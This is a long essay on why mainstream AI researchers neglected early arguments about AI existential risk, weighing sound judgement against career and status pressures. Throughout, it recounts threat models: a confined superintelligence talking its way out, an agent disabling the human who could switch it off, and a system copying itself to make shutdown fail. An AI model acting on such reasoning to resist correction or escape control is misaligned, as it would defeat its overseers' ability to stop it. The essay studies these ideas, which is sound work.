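# Why mainstream AI researchers ignored early arguments about AI risk, and what the neglect cost

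## The early arguments and who could have answered them

In 1951, five years before artificial intelligence (AI) took shape as a field around the Dartmouth Conference, the mathematician Alan Turing told a radio audience to expect thinking machines to take control. A few writers extended his warning over the next six decades. They argued that a *superintelligence*, a machine that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, could escape human control with catastrophic results. At worst, it could cause human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, a danger known as *existential risk*.

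The "early arguments" are those about AI risk that appeared between 1951 and 2014. Most AI researchers did not answer them in those years, and many who replied later did so briefly. People still disagree about why. Some think the researchers judged well, some think they were protecting their reputations, and others blame how the arguments reached them.

### From Turing to Bostrom

Turing (1951) gave his talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* on *The '51 Society*, a BBC discussion programme from Manchester on which a panel debated each guest's talk. He said that once machines began to think, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and then rule people. He discussed how machines might learn, but said much less about why people would lose control of them.

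Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that people may understand what their machines are doing only after the machines have finished. He started from an IBM checkers program that learned from its own games and could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. Such machines act fast and carry out instructions literally, and an off switch is of little use to someone who does not know when to press it. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output that bankrupts its owner with unsold bottles, and a machine trained on war games that wins on points but sacrifices national survival. He concluded that people who use machines they cannot interrupt need to check beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is the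 one they actually want. These dangers do not require a machine cleverer than a person. For cleverer machines, he added a comparison with slavery, arguing that masters want slaves to be both intelligent and obedient, but the two do not go together.

The idea of runaway self-improvement came from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking. In a 1965 paper he defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gizmodo, in an article on the paper, noted that people who quote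 this passage usually leave out the proviso. They also leave out the paper's opening sentence. Good did not oppose building such a machine, and in that sentence he wrote that human survival depends on building one early.

Good thought the machine needed safeguards. According to the timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), Good proposed an association in 1970 to study the matter and hoped for a thorough discussion by 1980. (lukeprog is Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit concerned with AI risk.) Good also responded to the suggestion of cutting the power. He wrote that the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots.

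In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium, the mathematician and science fiction novelist Vernor Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He listed human extinction among the possible consequences. His main addition was an argument that confinement would fail. He reasoned that a mind locked in a house, thinking a million times faster than its jailers, would eventually find some "helpful advice" that got it released. He thought strict internal rules would also fail, because they would make a machine less able and competition would favour machines without them.

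Two papers from 2008 moved the discussion from speed to goals. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro argued that a system with harmless goals can still do harm, because advanced systems of any design will show certain "drives", tendencies that are present "unless explicitly counteracted". These include self-improvement, self-protection and the gathering of resources. He presented the paper at the first conference on *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning a machine able to do most intellectual tasks about as well as a person, and used a chess robot as his example (Self-Aware Systems, *AGI-08 Talk*, 2009). In the other paper, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, combined Good's idea of an intelligence explosion with the problem of motivation. He argued that human values are complicated, and that a machine that captured them only roughly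 might pursue something worthless with great skill. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the institute's summary by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, also begins with Good's idea.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its standard vocabulary. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) traces the steps from his thought experiment about a machine that turns the Earth into a paperclip factory because someone told it to make paperclips, through the two theses about goals set out below, to his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which collected the whole case.

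These statements all appeared outside the main AI conferences: on the radio, in a general science magazine, at a NASA symposium, at a newly founded AGI meeting, and in philosophy and futurism outlets.

### The shared argument

The authors differed on dates and on how alarmed to be. Put together, their case has five premises.

1. **Machines may surpass us.** Nothing known rules out AGI, and nothing suggests that machine ability would stop at the human level.
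2. **They may improve themselves.** A machine that is good at designing machines can work on its own successor. An *intelligence explosion* is the case where this makes it far more capable in a short time.
3. **Intelligence does not fix goals.** Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, so a system can have a great deal of it and still care only about paperclips.
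4. **Most goals favour survival and resources.** A machine that no longer exists cannot reach its goal, whatever the goal is, and more computing power or material nearly always helps. *Instrumental convergence* is Bostrom's name for this tendency of very different goals to produce the same intermediate aims.
5. **Intended goals are hard to specify.** *Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Bostrom's illustration is a machine told to make exactly one million paperclips and then stop. It can never be quite certain of its count, so it has a reason to go on counting, and to turn more and more of the planet into counting equipment.

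If all five hold, a superintelligence built without great care would probably have goals its makers did not intend, and it would have reasons to stop them from correcting it.

The premises do not carry equal weight. The intelligence explosion mostly removes time: it makes the first serious mistake likelier to be the last. Take it away and the danger shrinks, but machines that surpass people slowly, with wrong goals and a reason to resist correction, would still be a problem. So a critic who refutes the explosion has answered Good and Vinge, and has left most of Wiener and Omohundro standing. (How the premises have fared since is a separate matter, for later.)

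### What mainstream researchers said before 2014

"Mainstream researchers" here means people who publish at the main AI and machine learning conferences and journals, or hold senior posts in the field. One of them, Arthur Samuel of IBM, answered Wiener within months. Samuel had written the checkers program that Wiener used as evidence, and his reply appeared in *Science* on September 16, 1960. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote. He argued that it has no will, that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", and that its apparent intentions are the programmer's or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" (quoted in Today in Science History, *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*).

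Samuel's reply is forceful, but its target is odd. Wiener had opened his article by attacking the slogan that nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put into it, and the bottle factory in his example has no will of its own. It ruins its owner by doing what he asked. Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" are also close to the problem Omohundro later identified, since a drive to stay switched on is a subsidiary intention derived from whatever goal the programmer supplied.

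Samuel gave a better answer four years later, when he spoke to *Fortune* magazine. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) reports his view that people must understand thinking better before they can build better thinking machines, and that their control will grow with their understanding. This is a real argument because it denies that machines' capabilities can grow faster than people's understanding. By 1981 he was less patient. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) described Wiener as having an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and called the fears largely unjustified. In the same short comment, he faulted Wiener for underrating in 1952 what computers would be able to do.

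Other founders of the field enthusiastically accepted the first premise. Burck found Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicting programs that could do practically everything a human brain does, and Marvin Minsky of MIT expecting machines to be smarter than people in many ways within thirty years. Any account of the neglect has to recognize that some leading researchers in the 1960s did not think such machines were far off. Minsky himself later wrote a warning, in a 1984 afterword to one of Vinge's science fiction stories. He described programs built to make themselves ever more powerful as the "ultimate risk", and said that a slight accident of careless design could lead them to put their goals ahead of ours.

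Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of old AI forecasts, found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level machines even as a medium-term possibility, partly because earlier predictions had failed publicly. Researchers therefore had little occasion to discuss superhuman machines.

The field came closest to an official answer in 2009, through a panel on its long-term future commissioned by Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including prominent mainstream researchers such as Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell, Sebastian Thrun, Barbara Grosz and Oren Etzioni. They conferred by email and phone for several months and met in California in February 2009. That July, several of them presented highlights in a one-hour session at the International Joint Conference on Artificial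 Intelligence, according to the conference's announcement (IJCAI, 2009).

Horvitz and Selman (2009) summarised the findings in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. One of three subgroups considered loss of control. The panel reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion and expressed "overall skepticism" about such an explosion, a "coming singularity" and large-scale loss of control. The group recommended telling outsiders how unlikely these outcomes were and sharing "the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists". The interim report does not explain that rationale. The closest it comes is a remark that AI scientists themselves found the pace of progress somewhat disappointing. It attributes the worry to lay people, futurists and science fiction, and names Ray Kurzweil and Isaac Asimov but not Wiener, Good or Omohundro. It does not discuss whether intelligence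 determines a system's goals, or whether most goals would give a system reason to preserve itself. Members did agree, though, that research into verifying what complex systems will do was valuable, and some wanted a sharper definition of "intelligence explosion" and technical work on how likely one was.

Bart Selman, who chaired the panel with Horvitz, recalled about five years later in *Intelligence Explosion* that the warnings had come "from outside AI" and had struck the panel as too alarmist.

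Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig gave AI risk a few pages near the end of the 2010 edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook. They cited Omohundro and Yudkowsky and described Minsky's thought experiment in which a machine told to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, takes over the Earth's resources to build more computers. In 2011 and 2012, the blogger Alexander Kruel asked researchers about AI risk and posted their answers online. Many gave forecasts, so they were evidently willing to discuss the subject when asked.

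### Three kinds of silence

"Ignored" covers several different things, and they call for different explanations.

Some researchers had not heard the arguments. Good complained in 1965 that people seldom made his point outside science fiction. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, still listed ignorance of the literature among the common causes of doubt. He is a partisan who compares sceptics to climate change deniers, so his diagnosis should be discounted somewhat, but it is plausible given where the arguments were published. Ignorance is least plausible at the start and end of the period. Wiener wrote in *Science* and told U.S. News & World Report, in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, that there was "definitely" a danger of computers getting the upper hand, and after 2010 the arguments were in the textbook.

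Other researchers had heard the arguments but did not reply, so their reactions are almost entirely missing from the published record. Their silence might reflect a considered judgement, embarrassment or lack of time, and we can only find out which by asking them.

A few replies did not address the premises. Samuel's in 1960 is the clearest case, and the 2009 interim report comes close, since it gives a verdict with almost no reasoning. Yampolskiy quotes Russell on how technical audiences react when they first meet the problem. Some listeners deny that it is real, some say there are more important things to work on, and some offer an instant fix. Denial can engage the premises if it comes with an argument, but "just switch it off" usually does not engage them, because Good had already dealt with that proposal in 1970.

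### Three explanations and what they predict

*Sound judgement*: researchers reasonably concluded, on the evidence they had, that the danger was too remote or too vague to deserve their limited time.

*Status and careers*: researchers kept away because the subject threatened their reputation, their funding or their view of their own work.

*Presentation*: the arguments reached researchers in a form, and from places, that made them hard to recognise as technical claims.

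| | Sound judgement | Status and careers | Presentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did researchers know the arguments? | Yes, at least well enough to weigh them | Often yes, with more private interest than public comment | Mostly no; they knew a film version |
| What reasons did they give? | Reasons about evidence: no path to AGI, nothing to test | Remarks about the people making the claims, or harm to the field | Objections to things nobody had argued, such as machines with a will or a grudge |
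| Did restating the arguments help? | Little, without new evidence | Little, unless someone eminent did the restating | Yes, and fairly soon |
| What later changed minds? | Systems that could do much more | Endorsements, money and respectable jobs | Papers in the field's own terms, with problems to work on |

Some of these predictions overlap. A researcher worried about reputation may sincerely say that AGI is too far off, so the reasons researchers gave are only weak evidence of whether sound judgement or concern for status drove them. Striking new systems also bring money and prestige, which makes the last row harder to interpret. The cleanest test would be whether researchers changed their minds when someone restated the argument well, with no new evidence and no famous name attached.

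## The case that ignoring the arguments was sound judgement

In 1963 Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and attended the Dartmouth Conference, considered what people should do if machines became smarter than humans and started to take over. He judged from the "I.Q. level" of the machines of his day, and from how hard it was to program anything general, that this was a bridge "a long way in the future, if we ever have to cross it". Muehlhauser quotes the passage in his study of old AI forecasts.

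People who defend the neglect have mostly expanded on Shannon's answer. They argue that forecasts of thinking machines had failed for decades, that nobody knew how to build such machines, and that no experiment could test the claims about them. They also argue that researchers' time was better spent on nearer problems. Most of these statements date from 2012 onwards, as press coverage and then Bostrom's book made the question hard to avoid. They are therefore better evidence of the reasons a researcher could give than of what kept researchers away in 1985.

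### Forecasts that failed

Anyone following AI in 2005 could see that several predictions had failed, including some by people raising the alarm. Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Good, one of those raising the alarm, guessed in 1962 that his intelligence explosion would come in 1978. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years.

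Muehlhauser found the field's forecasting record somewhat better than its reputation. He puts the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973, but thinks later writers exaggerate it. Simon's best-known forecast, from 1960, was that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, but in the same passage he expected people to keep their advantage in some manual and face-to-face jobs. In 1970 *Life* quoted Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying it. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, while 42% thought it would take more than 50.

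The collection Muehlhauser examined has only three individual forecasts from 1971 to 1992. He thinks the AI boom of the early 1980s was mainly about *expert systems*, programs that apply a specialist's knowledge to one narrow job. The collection is a poor guide to what ordinary researchers expected, because about 70% of its 65 forecasts come from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of 1990s futurists and the people Kruel interviewed.

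Muehlhauser also tried to work out what he would have believed at the time. With under 15 hours of study, mostly spent talking to optimists like Simon and Minsky, he might well have shared their optimism. With more than 40 hours, he thinks he would probably have held a view close to Shannon's. This is decent support for the view that ignoring the arguments was sound judgement, since it suggests that a careful outsider would also have thought human-level machines were a long way off.

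However, the same study also discusses the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised the AI methods of the day in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation. Muehlhauser expected his argument to be bad but found it largely correct. AI researchers had rarely answered it, and often misdescribed it when they did. Dreyfus thought the field was much further from its goal than its leaders did, which is close to the opposite of Good's message, yet the field passed over both men. Because researchers gave so little attention to the best case that the goal was far off, it is harder to credit them with weighing the evidence about its distance.

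In Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), the roboticist Rodney Brooks cited an analysis by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions made since 1950. Experts had done no better than non-experts, and both tended to predict human-level AI 15 to 25 years from when they were writing. Brooks concluded that "no one knows, they just guess". Yet in the same article he called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". If an expert's guess of twenty years is worthless, so is Brooks's guess of several centuries, which leaves a wide range of possible dates, including some early ones.

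### No known route

Brooks's better argument was that machines lacked the necessary abilities. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on data, could sort pictures of cats from other pictures, but it gave a machine no understanding of what a cat is and no desires. He wrote that the Roomba, perhaps the robot with the most volition in the world, did not know that humans exist. A machine that set out to harm people would need intentions, an understanding of human motives, and hands or tools good enough to outmanoeuvre us. He compared building such a machine with getting an aircraft to land on a branch as a bird does. People had built winged aircraft for over a century before anyone managed that, and success came from working out the mathematics of stalling as well as from faster computers. He thought that if researchers were "spectacularly lucky", thirty years might bring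 AI with the intentions of a lizard.

Andrew Ng, a deep learning researcher who built AI systems at Google and then became chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, made the same point. In an interview for Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he saw no realistic path from current work to software that turns evil. He noted that the best English–Chinese translation systems had processed far more text than a person could read in a lifetime, yet still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that people must learn in a very different way and that human-level AI would need significantly different ideas.

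Ng then made the best-known comparison on this side of the debate. He said he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. The problem might be real in hundreds or thousands of years, but he did not know how to work on it productively now. He was explaining how he spent his own time. A year later, according to Fortune (2016), he told a conference that "worrying about killer robots today" was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars, which was a judgement of other people's concern. He added that he did not object to committees on the subject but did not want to sit on one. Later still, the *Written Statement of Andrew Ng* to a US Senate forum called the fears "vastly overhyped". His original choice about his own work is much easier to defend as sound judgement than this later dismissal of the fears.

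In 2019, the textbook author Stuart Russell responded to Ng's Mars comparison in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He argued that when to start on a problem depends on how long the solution takes as well as on when the problem arrives. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work on it. He also thought Ng had the analogy backwards, because nobody is shipping billions of people to Mars, whereas governments and companies already spend heavily on making AI more capable. A closer match would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

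Russell is right about lead times. But the asteroid in his analogy has a known path and date, and Ng says AI has neither. Their real disagreement is about whether anyone could do useful work before it was clear how advanced AI would be built.

A stronger version of the objection is that superhuman AI is impossible. Russell quotes a report from AI100, a long-running study of AI's effects, which calls a race of superhuman robots probably not "even possible". He points out that the report gives no argument for this, and asks what evidence could show that no physical arrangement of atoms outperforms a brain. Brooks's and Ng's arguments don't support so strong a claim.

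Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disputes of this kind depend less on technical facts than on beliefs about how technology develops over the long run. They put a heavy burden of argument on people who predict transformation, which helps the sceptics. But their account also weakens the sceptics' claim to authority, because expertise in building classifiers does not make someone an expert on the next century of technology.

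### Nothing to test

Pei Wang's view is useful evidence because he was trying to build AGI himself. In April 2012 he debated Muehlhauser by email. They agreed that AGI's safety was an important issue but disagreed about whether anyone could study it yet (Muehlhauser and Wang, 2012, *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue*).

Wang argued that any intelligent system has to adapt, so its goals will change with experience, and the goals its designers give it at the start will not determine its later goals. He therefore expected safety to depend mainly on education. Researchers would learn how to educate such machines by working with "baby AGIs", much as parents learn by raising children. He thought people had no chance of knowing how to make such a machine safe until they knew how to build one, and that nobody had the evidence to ask other researchers to slow down.

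Muehlhauser answered that a capable system has a reason to protect its final goals from change, since changing them would make it less likely to achieve them. He also listed problems that people could work on without a finished design, such as working out what people value. Wang addressed neither point, and replied that both men had made their beliefs clear and that trying to convince each other at that stage would not be an efficient use of their time.

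Wang's position is coherent and justifies working on AGI before working on its safety, but it does not justify everything he reported about his colleagues. He wrote that the AGI community had ignored Yudkowsky's proposals for "friendly AI" because people "have not bothered to criticize" them. Researchers working on speech recognition had even less reason to criticize them than those building AGI. Wang himself had not been able to obtain the Bostrom paper that Muehlhauser relied on, and he guessed at its assumptions.

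Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who directed AI research at Facebook, put the point more colourfully in a 2019 Facebook thread, preserved on *LessWrong* as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Until somebody had "a hint of a beginning of a design" for an autonomous machine of non-trivial intelligence, he wrote, they were all "arguing about the sex of angels". Russell replied that the argument applies to any system that optimises a fixed objective, and that one can see the problem without knowing how future systems will get better at optimising. LeCun had a fair answer, which was that developers trained the systems of 2019 in advance, and the systems then did their task without consulting the objective, so they could not pursue it by new means.

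Wang and LeCun had claimed that nobody could test the idea of self-improvement yet. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) claims instead that the idea has failed its tests. It asserts that every experiment designed to test self-improvement had produced modest gains for a cycle or two and then a plateau. The paper's evidence ends in 2025, and progress in 2026 has made it out of date. Even so, a field that can run these tests can no longer justify ignoring the arguments by saying there is nothing to test.

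### Nearer problems

Ng's other reason for staying away was that job losses worried him more than evil machines, as he told Splinter. In a 2017 interview with the Stanford Graduate School of Business, he argued that talk of evil AI served to cover up the displacement of workers. LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador make a similar complaint in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, listing weapons, unemployment and inequality as the risks that takeover stories distract from.

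In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) tested the complaint that talk of extinction takes attention from present harms. They wrote it out as premises and a conclusion, and found little evidence for it. (One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk.) Investment in AI rose alongside talk of extinction, but the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk, the opposite of what we would expect if the complaint were right. Interest in AI ethics held steady or grew.

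Their evidence concerns public attention after 2022, which can expand in a way that a researcher's working week cannot. Someone who spent 1998 on handwriting recognition could not also spend that time on something else, and had good reason to prefer a problem with data, rivals and a measure of success. Nearer problems therefore justify most researchers in not changing subject, but they hardly justify a whole field having almost nobody working on AI risk.

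Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, argued that gloomy predictions leave out AI's benefits, such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Russell replies that nobody calls nuclear safety engineers opponents of electricity, and that Chernobyl held back nuclear power more than the people who warned about reactors did.

### Objections to the arguments themselves

A researcher who thought the premises were false would need none of these excuses. Some objections to the premises are weak, though. Russell reports hearing the argument that superhuman AI is nothing to fear because calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world. He thinks this hardly deserves an answer. A calculator does one kind of task and makes no plans, so its harmlessness is no evidence that a machine that makes plans would be safe.

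LeCun and Zador argued in *Scientific American* that people confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate. An animal can have the first without the second, as with orangutans, which are clever but live mostly alone. Evolution gave our ancestors both, but AI never went through natural selection, so it has no survival instinct unless someone builds one in.

Russell answered with a *Markov decision process*, a standard mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions step by step to collect reward. In his example, the agent's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human has some chance, however small, of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that disables the human. The best plan then includes pressing the button, even though nobody has given the agent hatred, ambition or a will to live.

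LeCun replied that only a very stupid designer would omit safeguards from the objective, just as only a stupid one would build a car without brakes, and that people could correct an objective when it went wrong. Zador thought that attacking humans would rarely be the best plan in practice, because humans retaliate. Both men were conceding the point in dispute, because if designers need safeguards, the behaviour can arise without any built-in drive. The question then is whether the safeguards will work. Yoshua Bengio, another deep learning pioneer, who moderated the discussion, drew the same conclusion and suggested that LeCun and Zador, unlike Russell, were content with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem.

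Russell's model counts against the excuse that there was nothing to work on. The mathematics it uses dates from the 1950s, so researchers could have written the model down at almost any point in the six decades that followed. It does not show that real systems will behave as it describes.

Russell calls "we can always just switch it off" perhaps the most common response among AI researchers. He answers that a superintelligent machine would foresee the attempt, and that we could no more stop it that way than we could beat the Go program AlphaGo just by putting stones on the right squares. Swoboda and colleagues treat the switch as one of several checkpoints at which people might intervene. They doubt the checkpoints would work once a superintelligence exists, since it could copy itself or make a shutdown too damaging. They find refusing to build one more promising, but this requires people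 to recognise the danger in time and to cooperate, and no leading laboratory joined the pause that an open letter requested in 2023.

The case against late checkpoints, such as an off switch, depends heavily on defining superintelligence to include superhuman planning and persuasion. An off switch may work perfectly well on a machine of ordinary ability. How reassuring that is depends on how quickly machines go from ordinary ability to superintelligence.

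Swoboda and colleagues also consider the argument that the real danger is human recklessness, so curbing it would be enough. They reply that one may have to study takeover scenarios to learn which kinds of recklessness matter.

*Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, is the most careful of the early rebuttals. Davis praised the opening chapters of Bostrom's book but attacked the rest. He denied that intelligence is a single quantity that can grow almost without limit. Running a mind ten times faster, he argued, only saves time, because the slower mind can do the same things if people wait. He also doubted that more intelligence brings a proportional increase in power. The last small increase in brain size gave humans control of the planet, but the much larger increases before it had no such effect. A superintelligence might therefore be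 much more intelligent than humans and still have no more power over them than an elephant has over a mouse.

Davis thought morality was one of the easier problems in AI. He argued that a machine able to manipulate people would have to understand what they consider right, and he could not see why it would be hard to make the machine follow that understanding. He proposed choosing a group of admirable people who are now dead and telling the machine to do nothing that most of them would seriously have disapproved of.

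*Davis on AI capability and motivation*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), objected that Davis had attributed stronger claims to Bostrom than he made. Bostrom had not said that intelligence could be infinite or that building it would be easy. The more serious problem with Davis's argument is that a machine could understand morality without caring about it. Brooks similarly said that a program clever enough to subvert society would understand the trouble it was causing. Russell's answer, which applies to both men, is that the machine may understand the trouble perfectly well but will not care about it unless its objective takes it into account. Davis's recipe is an attempt to write such an objective, so his hostile book review in effect contained alignment research. He also accepted that general AI is "potentially dangerous", and had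 no objection to rules that would halt research far short of human intelligence.

The objections to the intelligence explosion have held up better as arguments. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) lists the philosopher David Thorstad's 2024 critique among those that find too little support for the explosion's premises about rapidly accelerating growth. The AI researcher Toby Walsh had shown one way the growth could fail in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). Suppose each generation of machine improves by half as much as the one before. Starting from a level of 1, the gains are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1, so the machine never gets past double its starting intelligence, however often it redesigns itself. Walsh also cites the "complexity brake" of Paul Allen, the Microsoft co-founder, which is the idea that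 the problems may get harder faster than the machines get better.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives exact conditions for a singularity, defined as infinite capability within a finite time. A singularity occurs if and only if the rounds of self-improvement take a finite total time and their gains add up without limit. Walsh's machine fails the second condition. A machine whose gains shrink more slowly, as 1/n, where n is the number of the round, can meet it. That machine would then reach a singularity if its rounds also shortened fast enough, for instance as 1/n<sup>1.01</sup>.

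The strict result is less useful to either side than it looks. If the first of those rounds takes a year, the singularity arrives after about a century, which would give people plenty of warning. A different machine could become enormously more capable at every round and never reach a singularity, because its rounds do not shorten enough. People need to know how far and how fast capability rises beyond the human level, and no theorem establishes that. Thorstad and Walsh give good reasons not to assume an explosion, but they do not show that improvement stops near the human level.

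### What limited attention can justify

Scientists in any field have limited attention and cannot investigate every warning they receive. *Filtering* is their practice of setting most claims aside without full study. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose a field receives 1,000 alarming claims, of which 2 are true. A quick look at each claim takes 1 unit of effort and passes 80% of the true claims and 5% of the false ones. A full study of a claim takes 100 units and shows whether it is true.

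| Stage | Claims left | True claims among them | Cost of the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any look | 1,000 | 2 | 0 |
| After a quick look at every claim | 51.5 | 1.6 | 1,000 |
| After a full study of those left | 1.6 | 1.6 | 5,150 |

The whole process takes 6,150 units and finds 1.6 true claims on average, which is about 3,800 units per true claim. Full studies of all 1,000 claims would take 50,000 units per true claim, so the quick look is well worth doing. But only about 3% of the claims that pass the quick look are true.

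That 3% is the best defence the mainstream researchers have. A professor who read Good or Omohundro, found the argument interesting, and still didn't start a research programme was passing up work that would very probably have come to nothing. Wang and LeCun can strengthen the defence by denying that 100 units is enough to settle a claim. If a study takes 1,000 units, finding each true claim takes about 33,000.

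Neither figure justifies refusing to read the arguments. The quick look still takes only 1 unit, and it raises the chance that a surviving claim is true from 0.2% to 3%. Skipping it saves almost nothing and means finding none of the true claims. The researcher also has to look at the claim's content. Judging only by whether a claim resembles science fiction may pass true and false claims at the same rate, in which case the claims that pass are no more likely to be true than those rejected.

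A field can also take a second look at a claim after reading it and before founding a programme. Suppose the second look takes 10 units and has the same error rates as the first, but independent errors. About 3.8 claims survive both looks, and roughly a third of them are true. The number of units spent per true claim found falls to about 1,500, although the field misses more true claims. In practice, a second look might be a seminar or a critical review like Davis's, neither of which commits anyone to a career.

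The calculation is also a better defence of individual researchers than of the field. If a full study takes one person a year, 3,800 units is 38 years of work. No single researcher could justify that on such odds, but it is a small amount of work for a field with thousands of members when the claim is about human extinction.

### Judging by what people knew

A *missed warning* is a true and important claim that a field sets aside. In the example, a field that follows its procedure perfectly still misses one true claim in five at the first look. A missed warning therefore does not prove bad judgement, and the growth of AI since 2014 does not alone show that the researchers of 1985 judged badly. By the same reasoning, if superintelligence turned out to be harmless, that would not show that anyone who dismissed the arguments without reading them had judged well.

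Judged by what researchers knew at the time, ignoring the arguments becomes harder to defend in later decades. In 1975 a researcher could point to a string of failures and to machines that could barely manage simplified problems. Shannon's reasoning still held, and it was sensible not to start a programme. His reasoning held fairly well in 1995. By 2012 deep learning had begun to work, and Russell and Norvig had put the arguments into the standard textbook. The facts that had justified ignoring the arguments were changing, and reconsidering them now took less effort and was more likely to be worthwhile. Ng's point about translation was good evidence when he made it, but it no longer applied once machines stopped translating badly.

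Reasons for ignoring an argument can stop applying, so they need to be written down for others to check later. Shannon wrote his down in two clauses, but the 2009 AAAI panel did not record its reasons, so a reader in 2012 could not check whether the grounds for its scepticism still applied.

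## The case that status, careers and the field's past explain the neglect

David Krueger used to assume that AI researchers had good reasons not to worry about human extinction. He joined the field in 2013, largely because the danger worried him, and spent the next ten years arguing with colleagues about it. In *Facing AI extinction*, a 2023 article for *New Scientist*, he wrote that the main reasons for their lack of concern were "cultural and historical". If he is right, researchers cited failed forecasts and missing evidence mostly to defend an attitude they already had.

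### The AI winters

The field has gone through two *AI winters*, periods when it lost funding and reputation after its promises failed. The first came in the 1970s and the second began in the late 1980s. The British government withdrew most of its support after the mathematician James Lighthill criticised the field in a 1973 report. Krueger writes that by 2012, after several cycles of hype, most researchers had narrowed their ambitions to particular tasks, such as autonomous driving, and had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence.

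Past hype about AI hurt the warnings because both predicted superhuman machines. A researcher who said in 1995 that such machines would be dangerous was also saying that they were possible, and colleagues had heard that before. Yann LeCun complained on Google+ in 2013 that hype had "killed AI four times in the last five decades". Andrew Davison, a professor of robot vision at Imperial College London, wrote on his website that he had taken the prospect of superhuman AI very seriously since 2006, and introduced this as "going out on a limb in the proper scientific circles".

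But the AI winters are also part of the case for sound judgement. A researcher could learn from them that predictions of human-level AI tend to be wrong, or only that making such predictions damages a career. The first lesson would make a researcher equally sceptical in public and in private, while the second alone would lead them to speak more openly in private. The winters also cannot explain the earliest replies, since Samuel dismissed Wiener in 1960, when the field was full of confidence.

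### Outsiders, science fiction and the edge of the field

Most of the people who revived the arguments after 2000 held no post in AI. Yudkowsky was self-taught and Bostrom was a philosopher. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, which freed them from academia's drawbacks but may have deprived them of some of its strengths. One of those strengths is that people will listen to a stranger who holds a university post.

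When Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates expressed concern, Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) objected that none of them had worked substantially with AI, and asked what "actual AI researchers" thought. That is a reasonable question for someone with limited time, and Stuart Russell, the textbook author, should have been a good answer, because he had been speaking publicly about the risk since 2013. But Krueger recalls that deep learning researchers wrote Russell off as "GOFAI" ("good old-fashioned AI"), meaning the methods that came before machine learning. Russell's argument about fixed objectives does not depend on the methods he made his name with.

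Sociologists have studied this sort of exclusion in older sciences. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, Gieryn (1983) uses the term *boundary-work* for how scientists, when describing science to the public, attribute selected characteristics to it so that a rival activity falls outside it. Scientists who do this well gain authority and career opportunities, deny both to people they regard as pseudoscientists, and protect their research from political interference.

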